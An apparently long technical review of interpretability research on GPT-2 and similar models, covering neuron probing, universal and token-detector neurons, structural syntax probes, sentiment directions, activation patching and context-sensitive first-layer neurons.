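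To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers set one to zero on every token and measured the change in loss, the model's average prediction error. Zeroing the French neuron in Pythia-70M raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. Zeroing one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. The loss in other contexts barely changed.

Setting the neuron to zero has little effect outside French partly because its activation there is already close to zero. The increase on French text is more informative because it shows that the model's predictions depend on the neuron. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, three times as many as Pythia-70M, so a single context neuron may matter less there than the 8% suggests.

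It's also hard to establish that these neurons respond to exactly one thing. The French neuron fires on French names in English text, and many code neurons don't fire in comments. The language data came entirely from the European Parliament, so some probes may have picked up style or subject matter instead of language. Patents and medical abstracts differ in vocabulary and format as well as topic, so the experiment supports the idea that middle layers track broad context but doesn't isolate topic.

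### Neuron types by depth in GPT-2

The closest comparison for GPT-2 is a January 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who examined five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights. Using 100 million tokens of text, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other copies for every neuron in one copy. They averaged these correlations, subtracted the average obtained with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

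By this standard, 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The threshold is arbitrary, and a neuron that fails it may still have a clear meaning in its own model. The team grouped many of the universal neurons by what they respond to or do.

| Type of neuron | Responds to, or does | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
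| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous-token | The token just before the current one | Layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
| Prediction | Makes a related set of next tokens more likely | Second half, increasing with depth |
| Suppression | Makes a related set of next tokens less likely | The last layers |

The layer numbers apply mainly to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, so even layers 4–6 are early. The team also found many neurons that respond to topics and contexts, such as places in Japan or medical writing, but these were harder to label automatically.

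Syntax neurons have no preferred depth, which counts against the "syntax early" half of the rule of thumb, at least for single neurons with simple grammatical meanings. Early layers are more distinctive for word identity than for syntax. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the single-token neurons extend the embedding. A common word can have up to four separate tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space precedes it, and some neurons respond differently to these variants.

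In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer damaged predictions far more than zeroing those in any deeper layer. This fits the idea that later layers depend on the first MLP for basic word information, although damage to the first layer also has more layers to spread through.

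The study also reports that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small works almost as well with about 94% of its MLP neurons removed, which is hard to believe without a clearer account of the control.

### Token detectors and inactive neurons in OPT

OPT is a family of GPT-style models from Meta. Its MLPs use ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero, so it is clear whether a neuron is active. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis used this property in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (September 2023) to study OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

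Across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, many neurons in the first half of the network never fired, including over 70% of those in some layers of the largest model. The second half had essentially no such neurons. Some of the inactive neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data.

The early layers also contained token detectors. A neuron counted as a token detector if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons.

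Each layer of the largest model had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered more than 10,000, since each layer added mostly new tokens. A researcher who hooks only one early layer may therefore find a clean neuron for "weather" but none for "school", because the detector for "school" is in another layer.

More than 80% of the detectors had outputs that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them and also promoted likely next tokens. They resemble Kearney's erase neurons in this respect.

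These results don't transfer directly to GPT-2 small. GELU has no exact equivalent of a permanently inactive ReLU neuron, and Voita and colleagues found fewer inactive neurons and token detectors in smaller models. Architecture also matters, since the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies layer norm after its attention and MLP modules instead of before them, had no inactive neurons.

### Hooking an early expansion layer

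Together, these studies suggest that an early expansion layer in GPT-2 holds plenty of information about the current word and its immediate neighbours, but that researchers shouldn't expect each phrase to have a neuron that responds only to it. A probe with several neurons is a better starting point than a search for the single best one. It also helps to test the selected neurons on a broad sample of text, including examples unrelated to the feature.

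The exact layer also matters. Pythia's MLPs run in parallel with attention, so the first one that can detect a two-word phrase is in layer 1. In GPT-2, the layer 0 MLP could do so.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* did not compare the expansion layer with the residual stream. A full linear probe on the stream might identify the same phrases without any MLP neuron. For example, if one direction in the stream marks "social" as the previous word and another marks "security" as the current word, a probe that adds the two signals has its highest output on "social security".

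People chose the features to probe for, and a model's own categories may not match them. One neuron scored above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. A neuron in the largest Pythia model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles used as modifiers. Sparse probing only handles yes-or-no features. It also probes each layer separately, so it can miss a feature that the network builds up over several layers, and it may leave out important neurons that duplicate those already chosen.

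The effect of model size depends on the feature. Probes for programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models, but probes for parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every size. For some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models needed the fewest. A large model may, for instance, replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The team used an early release of Pythia that EleutherAI has since updated.

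Later work suggests that single neurons are more useful than these 2023 results indicated. Arora and colleagues' comparison with sparse autoencoders is one example. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports another, Nick Cammarata's October 2026 estimate that about 70% of sampled GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Neither repeated the compound-word test in early layers of small models.

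Most newer models also use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show that such a neuron can behave differently for each of the four sign combinations of these values. In the last layer of OLMo-7B, they found a neuron whose link to the word "again" was clear only when both values were negative, which happened on about 17% of tokens. Ranking tokens by the neuron's strongest positive activations, as is common with GPT-2, would not have revealed this link.

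## Syntax: where sentence structure can be read in GPT-2

Most features found in early layers, such as plural nouns and two-word phrases, concern a single word or its neighbours. Syntax also includes links between distant words. In "The dog near the trees barks", the verb is singular because of "dog", even though the plural "trees" comes right before it. "Syntax is early" could therefore mean that early layers contain each word's class (such as noun or verb), local patterns of two or three words, or the syntax tree that links all the words of a sentence. A study that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on the other two.

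### Word class and local patterns

Word class can largely be read from the embedding, before the first block runs. Kearney reports scores of 81% to 91% there for plural nouns, past-tense verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Most English words have one usual class, so a fixed vector per token is often enough. But "duck" is a noun in "the duck" and a verb in "to duck", and GPT-2 needs at least one attention step to tell these apart.

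Attention heads also select words by class, at very different depths. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured where each head in GPT-2 small directs its attention across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The five heads that attend most to determiners, such as "the", are all in the first four layers. The five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three, perhaps because recognising a name takes more context. These measurements show where heads select a class of word, but the class can become readable many layers earlier.

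Local patterns also appear early. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists learned features for individual heads in GPT-2 small. In layers 0 and 1, many respond to a single token or to whatever follows a particular token. By layer 3, some respond to fragments such as "world's" plus the next word.

Local patterns are hard to separate from the syntax tree because neighbouring words are often linked in the tree. Vig and Belinkov found that attention follows grammatical links most closely in the middle layers. But the head that scored highest on this measure, head 11 in layer 4, attends to the previous token. In their data, a token had a 42% chance of a grammatical link to the one before it, so a head can score well without tracking grammar.

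### How a structural probe recovers a tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced a test for the whole dependency tree in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. A dependency tree connects the words of a sentence with one link fewer than there are words. "The dog near the trees barks" has six words and five links: The–dog, dog–barks, dog–trees, near–trees and the–trees. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "dog" and "barks", 2 for "trees" and "barks", and 3 for "near" and "barks".

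The probe takes the vector h of each word at one layer and multiplies it by a learned matrix B. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in a collection of parsed sentences. To test the probe on a new sentence, researchers compute the predicted distance between every pair of words. They then link the closest pairs first, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that the resulting tree contains.

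Suppose a probe predicts the following squared distances for the example, and larger ones for the other nine pairs.

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the–trees | 1 | 0.9 | Linked, correct |
| The–dog | 1 | 1.0 | Linked, correct |
| near–trees | 1 | 1.1 | Linked, correct |
| dog–trees | 1 | 1.2 | Linked, correct |
| trees–barks | 2 | 1.3 | Linked, wrong |
| dog–barks | 1 | 1.6 | Skipped, would close a loop |

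The UUAS is 4/5, or 0.8. That looks good, but the missing link is the one that determines the form of the verb.

Squared distances between vectors can match the distances in a tree exactly if each link has a length of 1 and its own perpendicular direction. Going from "trees" to "barks" via "dog" then takes two perpendicular steps, so the straight-line distance is √2 and its square is 2. Five dimensions are enough for this sentence. The actual test is harder because a single matrix B has to work for every sentence.

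A UUAS also needs a baseline. Linking each word to the next one gets two of the five links right in the example, and 48.9% in Hewitt and Manning's test data. An untrained recurrent network on top of context-free word vectors reached 59.8%, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that a model has learned about syntax trees. Layer 7 of the 12-layer BERT reached 79.8%.

### Tree scores across the layers of GPT-2

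Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, testing 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They trained a structural probe for every layer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English with 39,831 training sentences. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's embedding from its vector, leaving only what the attention and MLP modules added.

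Scores typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. Agarwal and colleagues report that the best layers for GPT-2 match those found by Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Both papers mark these layers on plots without stating their numbers. In GPT-2 small, blocks 4 and 5 are in both the middle third and the first half of the network, so they are a reasonable place to start a search, although this range is inferred rather than measured.

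Eisape and colleagues found that GPT-2 recovers trees almost as well as BERT models of similar size. This is surprising because GPT-2 cannot revise a word's vector when later words change the sentence's structure. In "Even though the band left the party went on", "the party" first looks like the object of "left". When "went" arrives, the vectors for "left" and "party" stay as they were, but the new vector for "went" is closer to "party" than the vector for "left" is. This changes the nearest-neighbour links, and the link between "left" and "party" drops out of the tree. The corrected tree depends on the vectors together, so it can't be found by probing the vector for "party" alone.

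The average score also hides large differences in how well individual links are recovered. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately in five models, including GPT-2 small. In all five, recovery fell steeply over the first few positions of distance between linked words, then levelled off. In their BERT results, links between a verb and its passive auxiliary were among the easiest to recover, while links between whole clauses were among the hardest. A layer can therefore have a respectable UUAS mainly because it captures short links.

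Probes may also rely on meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on grammatical sentences made of invented words, and the probes' performance dropped substantially. A probe that has learned to associate dogs with barking can link "dog" to "barks" without using the sentence's structure. Subtracting the embeddings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because attention and MLP outputs also carry word meaning.

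A different test places grammar somewhat earlier. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on the last token's vector in each layer of GPT-2 XL to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For each task, it recorded the first layer to reach 99% of the best score. On average, that layer was about 14 of 48 for syntax, 16 for morphology and 20 for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. The syntax figure is proportionally equivalent to layer 3.5 of the 12 in GPT-2 small.

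The morphology tasks mostly test agreement between words, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" versus "herself", so their later result doesn't mean that word class is late. The syntax result is compatible with a later peak for trees, because detecting one type of error is easier than recovering every link, and the first layer to get within 1% of the best score can be well before the best layer. Across 41 tasks, those whose sentences had deeper trees for their length tended to need more layers (r = 0.58). He and colleagues had already dropped the other 26 of the original 67 tasks because averages of context-free word vectors could solve them.

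### Tree scores and grammatical behaviour

If a probe measures a model's knowledge of syntax, models with better probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the ungrammatical version with "aggravates". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

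For each model, the team took the probe from the best layer and measured its average UUAS on the grammatical sentences. They then fitted a line across the models relating that score to BLiMP accuracy. The slope was 0.133, so a model with a UUAS ten points higher would be expected to score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and probe scores explained about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted R² = 0.049). Two other syntax probes also showed no significant relationship (p = 0.157 and p = 0.998).

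This failure to find a relationship rests on only 32 models, so a moderate relationship could still exist. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. That interval assumes the models are independent, which isn't quite true, since four are versions of GPT-2 and four are versions of Pythia. The BLiMP accuracies plotted by Agarwal and colleagues also range only from roughly 78% to 86%, which leaves little variation to explain.

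Among individual grammatical phenomena, only accuracy on agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to was significantly linked to probe scores. But a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so the agreement result could be a coincidence.

The team also looked at single links in four difficult sets of pairs. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". If the model relies on this link, it should tend to pass when the probe finds the link and fail when the probe misses it. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models.

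That is about what unrelated outcomes would produce. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model independently passes 70% of pairs, the two will match in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases. The match rate is a crude measure, though, because it depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the probe and the model each succeeded independently 90% of the time, they would match in 82% of cases.

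The verb test has a more basic problem in GPT-2. The model assigns probabilities to "aggravate" and "aggravates" from the vectors of the preceding words. The probe's link between "prints" and "aggravate" uses the verb's own vector, which doesn't exist until the model has read the verb. That link therefore cannot have caused the model's choice of verb form, although it can affect later words. A more relevant test would look for the subject's grammatical number in the vector at "vase", where GPT-2 predicts the verb.

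This timing problem doesn't apply to pairs such as "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find". The second is ungrammatical because "find" has no object, but this only becomes clear when the sentence ends. By then GPT-2 has vectors for both "what" and "find", so a link between them could affect the probability of the final full stop.

Output probabilities are an imperfect measure of grammatical information too. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, these probes were more accurate on BLiMP sentences than the models' output probabilities. Probes on the middle layers generally worked best. A model can therefore assign the higher probability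 to the ungrammatical sentence in a pair even though a linear probe could identify the grammatical one from its activations.

### Editing the parse in GPT-2

Agarwal and colleagues compared models without changing any activations. Their results are a good reason not to use UUAS as a measure of grammatical ability, but testing whether GPT-2 uses the syntax in a particular layer requires an intervention.

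Eisape and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 small and XL, using sentences that begin like "Even though the band left the party". They trained probes to predict the next step of a parser that reads from left to right, such as making "party" the object of "left". They then nudged GPT-2's vectors to raise the probe's probability for one reading, and measured how the probabilities of different continuations changed. Making "party" the subject of a new clause should make "went on" more likely.

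With one type of probe, a small neural network that takes two words' vectors, the edits had the expected effect in several layers of both models. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, which is the output of block 1 if layer 0 is the embedding. The paper gives the gain there as both eightfold and 3 nats, which is inconsistent because an eightfold gain is 3 bits, and 3 nats is a factor of about 20. It also calls the effects small in absolute terms.

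GPT-2's predictions can therefore depend on information about sentence structure in an early layer, even though whole parse trees are easiest to read from later layers. The effect of an edit at layer 2 doesn't show that GPT-2 works out the parse there, because ten more blocks can build on that edit, while an edit near the end has few blocks left to affect.

Edits based on a probe closer to Hewitt and Manning's, which uses distances between vectors, did not change the predictions as expected. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues showed in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that models store the same syntactic information in more than one form, which may explain this result. A probe may learn one copy while the model uses another, in which case editing the probe's copy has no effect. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores syntax. Tucker and colleagues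 designed probes that draw on all the copies, and found signs that models use syntax where earlier methods had found none.

### Depth and site for each kind of syntax

Word class is mostly readable from the embedding, and local patterns largely appear in layers 0–3 of GPT-2 small. Some short links and signs of grammatical errors are readable in the first third of the network, but the complete tree is usually most readable around the middle.

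None of the tree results supports reading the tree from the expansion layer. The structural probes for GPT-2 use the residual stream. B is a linear map, so the equivalence between linear classifiers before and after `c_fc` also holds for structural probes. Moving the probe to the pre-GELU values would therefore not reveal any more of the tree.

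## Tone: sentiment and register in GPT-2 small

"Tone" covers several properties that a model may handle at different depths. One is the polarity of a single word. "Wonderful" is positive and "dreadful" is negative in almost any sentence. Another is the polarity of a whole passage, which can differ from that of its words. "I would not hesitate to go back" is praise, even though "hesitate" leans negative. Tone also includes register, such as casual, legal or archaic language, and, more loosely, dialect, such as the choice between "colour" and "color". Register and dialect are separate from sentiment, so an angry letter and a thank-you note can share both.

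### A direction for positive and negative words

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the residual stream. They filled the gaps in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with two positive or two negative words. They then took the stream's vector at each adjective and searched for a direction that separates the positive adjectives from the negative ones. One of their five methods subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one. Another, K-means, sorts the vectors into two clusters without labels and uses the line between the two centres.

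In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The directions also worked on ordinary text. The team scored tokens from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and asked GPT-4 to label samples of them. Among the tokens with the most extreme scores, the direction's classification matched GPT-4's label 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. Most tokens with middling scores were neutral. Each direction was spread across many of the stream's coordinates, so a search for a single "sentiment coordinate" would probably fail.

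The table shows how well K-means directions from different layers of GPT-2 small classified new words. The adverbs came from a different template, about a traveller who walks somewhere in a good or bad mood. Layer 0 appears to be the embedding and layer 12 the output of the last block, so layer 6 is the output of block 5.

| Layer | New adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs in a new template |
|---|---|---|---|
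| 0 | 100% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 78.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 84.2% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 71.1% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 68.4% |
| 12 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 31.6% |

For adjectives and most verbs, polarity is readable before any block has run. Word class shows the same pattern, and the result supports "tone early" for single words. The polarity direction transfers best to a new kind of word and sentence around the middle of the network. However, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 38 adverbs, which would make the difference between layers 4 and 6 just two words. GPT-2 medium shows a similar delay, with adverb scores near 50% in every reported layer up to 7 and 94.7% at layer 11 of 24.

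Polarity may still be present at layer 12 despite the collapse there. K-means finds whichever split is largest, and by the last layer that split may depend more on the next word than on the current one.

### Negation in the early and middle layers

Context can change a word's polarity as it passes through the network. Tigges and colleagues followed the sentiment score of negated words in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". "Fail" and "doubt" began with negative scores and became positive after a few layers. The K-means score flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of 27 examples. The other methods gave figures from 78% to 100%.

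Individual MLP neurons seem to contribute to this change. The team looked for neurons whose output directions were unusually close to the sentiment direction or its opposite, and checked which text activated them. Neuron 1605 in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation. Neuron 671 in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and neuron 1237 in layer 6 responds to "but" after "not bad".

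The "hesitate" neuron in layer 3, the fourth block, responds differently to "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate", and the difference can be traced back to layer 1. Head 0 in that layer attends from "hesitate" to the previous token if it is "not", but ignores it if it is "always". Neuron 1154 in layer 2 then activates on "hesitate" in the "always" sentence but not in the "not" sentence, which affects the layer 3 neuron. GPT-2 small has therefore combined the two words into a meaning that neither has alone by the fourth block.

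These neurons are hand-picked examples, and the team did not test whether removing them changed the model's predictions. They do show that early MLPs do some processing of negation, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that GPT-2 integrates context late.

### Patching sentiment across all 12 layers

That claim comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025). Hatua patched activations in each layer of GPT-2 small and measured the resulting change in the output of a linear sentiment probe on the final layer. The probe was 95% accurate on held-out text.

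Hatua studied word polarity by comparing sentences that differed in one sentiment word and patching the activations at that word. The effects were strongest in layers 0–3 and peaked at layer 0. Across 2,000 pairs, patches at sentiment words had larger effects than patches at other words, with an average specificity score of 0.147. The effects also varied less between sentences in the early layers (average variability 0.038) than in layers 4–11 (0.356). Hatua concluded that early layers detect a word's polarity largely independently of context.

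A second experiment used 8,000 sentence pairs covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other effects of context. Hatua expected these effects to peak in the middle layers, but none did. Simple negation and sarcasm peaked at layer 11, while several other phenomena peaked in layers 0–2. Hatua took this to mean that one shared mechanism in layers 8–11 handles most kinds of context.

The paper's counts are inconsistent, however. It defines 14 phenomena but reports results for 15. It lists eight that peak at layer 11 and seven that peak early, but "conditional versus actual" statements are on both lists. The stated shares of 57% and 43% match eight and six out of 14. The paper also reports that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three strongest for 13 of the 15 phenomena, which would leave at most two that could peak in other layers, rather than six or seven. The two results may use different measures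 of strength, but Hatua doesn't explain the difference.

The middle layers are active even though the effect doesn't peak there. Across all the phenomena combined, layers 4–7 account for 39% of the effect, more than the third they would contribute if all layers contributed equally. Layers 8–11 account for 46% and layers 0–3 for 15%. If effects grow steadily with depth, the peak must be in the last layer, however much the middle layers contribute.

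### Why such patches favour the first and last layers

Hatua doesn't specify which site the patches replaced. If it was the residual stream, the results at both ends partly follow from the method. Replacing the stream at the swapped word as it enters block 0 is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it has the full effect. Patches at that word in later layers tend to have less effect no matter where the model detects polarity, because attention has already copied information to other tokens, as in the Mary and John example.

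The opposite applies at the token that the probe reads. If half of the information about a passage's sentiment has reached that token after block 5, a patch there recovers half of the effect. A patch after block 11 recovers the whole effect because it replaces the vector that the probe reads. The effect would therefore peak at layer 11 even if block 3 had computed the negation at another token. Patching only the attention or MLP outputs would not guarantee this peak, but late outputs would still reach the probe with few or no later blocks to alter them.

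Two of Hatua's supposed context effects are plain word swaps: "incredible" for "abysmal" and "fine" for "bad". Word polarity was strongest in layers 0–3 in the first experiment, but both swaps peaked at layer 11 in the second, so the late peak is not specific to context.

The sarcasm pairs have a related weakness. One changes "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather", and a model that didn't detect the sarcasm would still respond to the weaker adjective. In the negation pairs, adding "not" shifts every later word by one position, and Hatua doesn't explain how the patches were aligned.

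Of the phenomena tested, domain context gave the most distinctive result. An example is "haunting" applied first to a horror film and then to a romantic comedy. This is a relatively direct test of context because the sentiment word stays the same and only its surroundings change. The three strongest layers were 2, 3 and 4, which doesn't support late integration. The test still isn't clean, because "horror" and "romantic" have polarities of their own.

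### Sentiment gathered at nouns and punctuation

Token position matters as well as layer. In the movie template, GPT-2 small predicts a word such as "great" or "terrible" after "Conclusion: This movie is". Tigges and colleagues traced this prediction to nine attention heads. Heads in layers 6 and 7 attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and verb, and write sentiment information to that token. Heads in layers 8 and 9 move this information to the last token. Other heads, mainly in layers 10 and 11, read the adjective and verb directly.

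To check that these heads use the sentiment direction, the team patched their input at the adjective and verb. Changing it along that single direction reversed the model's preference between positive and negative endings in 58.3% of prompts, compared with 97% when they changed it along all directions.

This circuit could explain Hatua's late peak. The sentiment of the passage is already present at "movie" in the middle layers, but much of it reaches the last token only in layers 8–11. A probe at the last token would therefore find sentiment several layers later than a probe at "movie". However, the circuit covers only one sentence template, and the analysis focused on attention heads and largely left out the MLPs.

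The evidence for punctuation comes from larger models. The researchers gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by a sentence such as "John feels very", which the model had to complete with "excited" or "nervous". They then patched in information from a story with the preferences reversed, keeping the model's attention weights fixed so that it could not change where it attended.

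Patching each preference phrase together with its comma reduced the gap between the scores for the two answers by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. The commas therefore carried about as much usable sentiment as the phrases before them, even though a comma expresses no sentiment of its own.

Punctuation became more important as the relevant phrase moved further away. With no irrelevant text added, patching the periods in Pythia-2.8B had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15.

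Pythia-2.8B also used commas when classifying real film reviews. The researchers selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its starting accuracy was 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at the commas lowered it to 82%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than one percent.

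Tigges and colleagues attribute nearly half of the direction's effect to the commas. This is right for accuracy, where the commas account for 18 of 38 points. But they account for about a quarter (18 of 71 points) of the effect on the difference between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", which is less sensitive to borderline cases.

In a third model, Pythia-1.4B, directions from the toy template usually transferred best to real reviews near the middle of the network. A direction trained to change the model's predictions reversed 53.5% of them, but the K-means direction reversed only 14.8%. A direction that separates words almost perfectly may therefore have limited effect on how the model classifies a passage.

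None of these Pythia results gives a layer number for GPT-2 small. GPT-1, which also has 12 blocks, is a closer match. Hanish's *Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1* reports that blocks 0–5 carry almost no sentiment contrast at the period and that blocks 7–11 are the ones to use.

### How first-layer heads summarise a text

Register and dialect depend on word choices throughout a passage. Gibson (2025) showed in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* that GPT-2 small can start to collect information about these choices in its first block. Six of the 12 heads in layer 0 (heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) spread their attention over a long stretch of text, in a pattern that depends only weakly on which words the text contains.

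Gibson splits the attention that such a head pays to token x_i into a factor for its position and a factor for its identity:

weight_i = p_i · c(x_i) / D, where D = p_1 · c(x_1) + … + p_n · c(x_n).

Here p_i is the share of attention that position i would receive if all the tokens were identical, and c(x_i) measures how strongly the head favours the token there. The denominator D makes the weights sum to one. Both p_i and c(x_i) also depend on the current token and its position, which Gibson holds fixed.

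The split is approximate because layer norm mixes the token and position embeddings before the attention layer uses them. Across 100 texts, the approximate pattern typically placed about 5% of the attention on different tokens than the true pattern did.

D depends on every token in the passage, so the contribution of "colour" would change with the words around it, which makes the weights hard to read. If D is nearly constant, each token makes a fixed contribution that researchers can calculate once and reuse.

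Broad attention makes D stable, just as a large sample gives a stable average. If the tokens were independent, the variance of D would be approximately the variance of c times the sum of the squared position weights. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens, that sum is 500 × (1/500)² = 0.002. For a head that spreads it evenly over five tokens, the sum is 0.2. If c has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, D varies by about 2% in the first case and 22% in the second.

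Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson measured the denominators on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText. The denominators clustered around a central value for all six heads, but more loosely for heads 0, 6 and 8, which are sensitive to the density of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Program code, which has an unusual density of stop words, produced outliers for heads 6 and 8.

### Predicting neurons from the weights

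Gibson's next step was to take the six denominators from a single calibration text with an average density of stop words and treat them as constants. The positional weights of the six heads are similar, so one typical set can replace all six. The heads' combined contribution to the pre-GELU value of neuron j in the first MLP is then approximately

p_1 · s_j(x_1) + p_2 · s_j(x_2) + … + p_n · s_j(x_n).

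The score s_j(x) measures how strongly token x pushes neuron j up or down. To compute it, Gibson passes the token's embedding through the weights of each of the six heads, takes the dot product of each result with the neuron's input direction, and adds the six products. Apart from the calibration constants, everything comes from the model's weights. Every token in the vocabulary gets a score for each neuron, even if it never appears in the calibration text.

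A single word has little influence on such a sum. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, a token with a score of 5 adds only 0.05 to the neuron's input, while 20 such tokens add 1. These neurons therefore respond to the general vocabulary of a passage and need a fair amount of text to classify it.

Gibson looked for the most context-sensitive neurons by keeping those whose 20th-largest token score was above 5. This method found hundreds of neurons, many with an obvious theme in their highest-scoring tokens. Unlike sparse probing, it doesn't need a large collection of text, so an unrepresentative sample can't make a neuron look more specific than it is.

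### A neuron for Commonwealth and American English

One of these neurons separates Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "favour", "centre", "behaviour", "whilst" and "licence". Those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "behavior" and "gotten". The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it there by looking for strong activations.

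The neuron doesn't isolate dialect completely. "London", "BBC" and "NHS" also raise its input, and "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball" lower it. An American newspaper article about London might therefore raise the input somewhat, as British writing does. A good test would be to compare an article with two edited versions, one with only the spelling changed and one with only the place names changed.

Anyone running that test would first need to check the neuron's index. Gibson calls it neuron 704 in the main text but neuron 300 in a plot of its activity on British texts, and uses both numbers in the appendix.

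Other first-layer neurons seem to respond to register. The strongest tokens include "Yeah", "Honestly" and "Basically" for neuron 2576, "upon", "morrow" and "hath" for neuron 2533, and "hereby", "pursuant" and "thereof" for neuron 2282. The language model DeepSeek-R1 assigned the labels in the appendix from lists of tokens like these, and Gibson instructed it to leave out neurons with offensive or meaningless lists. The labels are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't measure how accurately a neuron detects casual or legal writing.

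Most of the listed neurons concern subjects such as programming, sport and medicine. Some combine subject and register. For example, neuron 65 responds to "quarterback" and "ESPN" but also to "guys", "gonna" and swear words. The first MLP of GPT-2 small evidently receives information about topic as well as tone, which is a problem for the rule of thumb.

Gurnee and colleagues found Pythia's context neurons mostly in the middle layers. This differs from GPT-2 partly because Pythia's first MLP, unlike GPT-2's, receives no attention output. Pythia also encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, which makes Gibson's separation of position from content much harder to apply.

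### How accurate the prediction is

For the main accuracy check, Gibson ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText and compared the six heads' predicted contribution with their true contribution. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation was 0.9485. The median fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.1426, so the approximation explains about 86% of the variance for a typical neuron.

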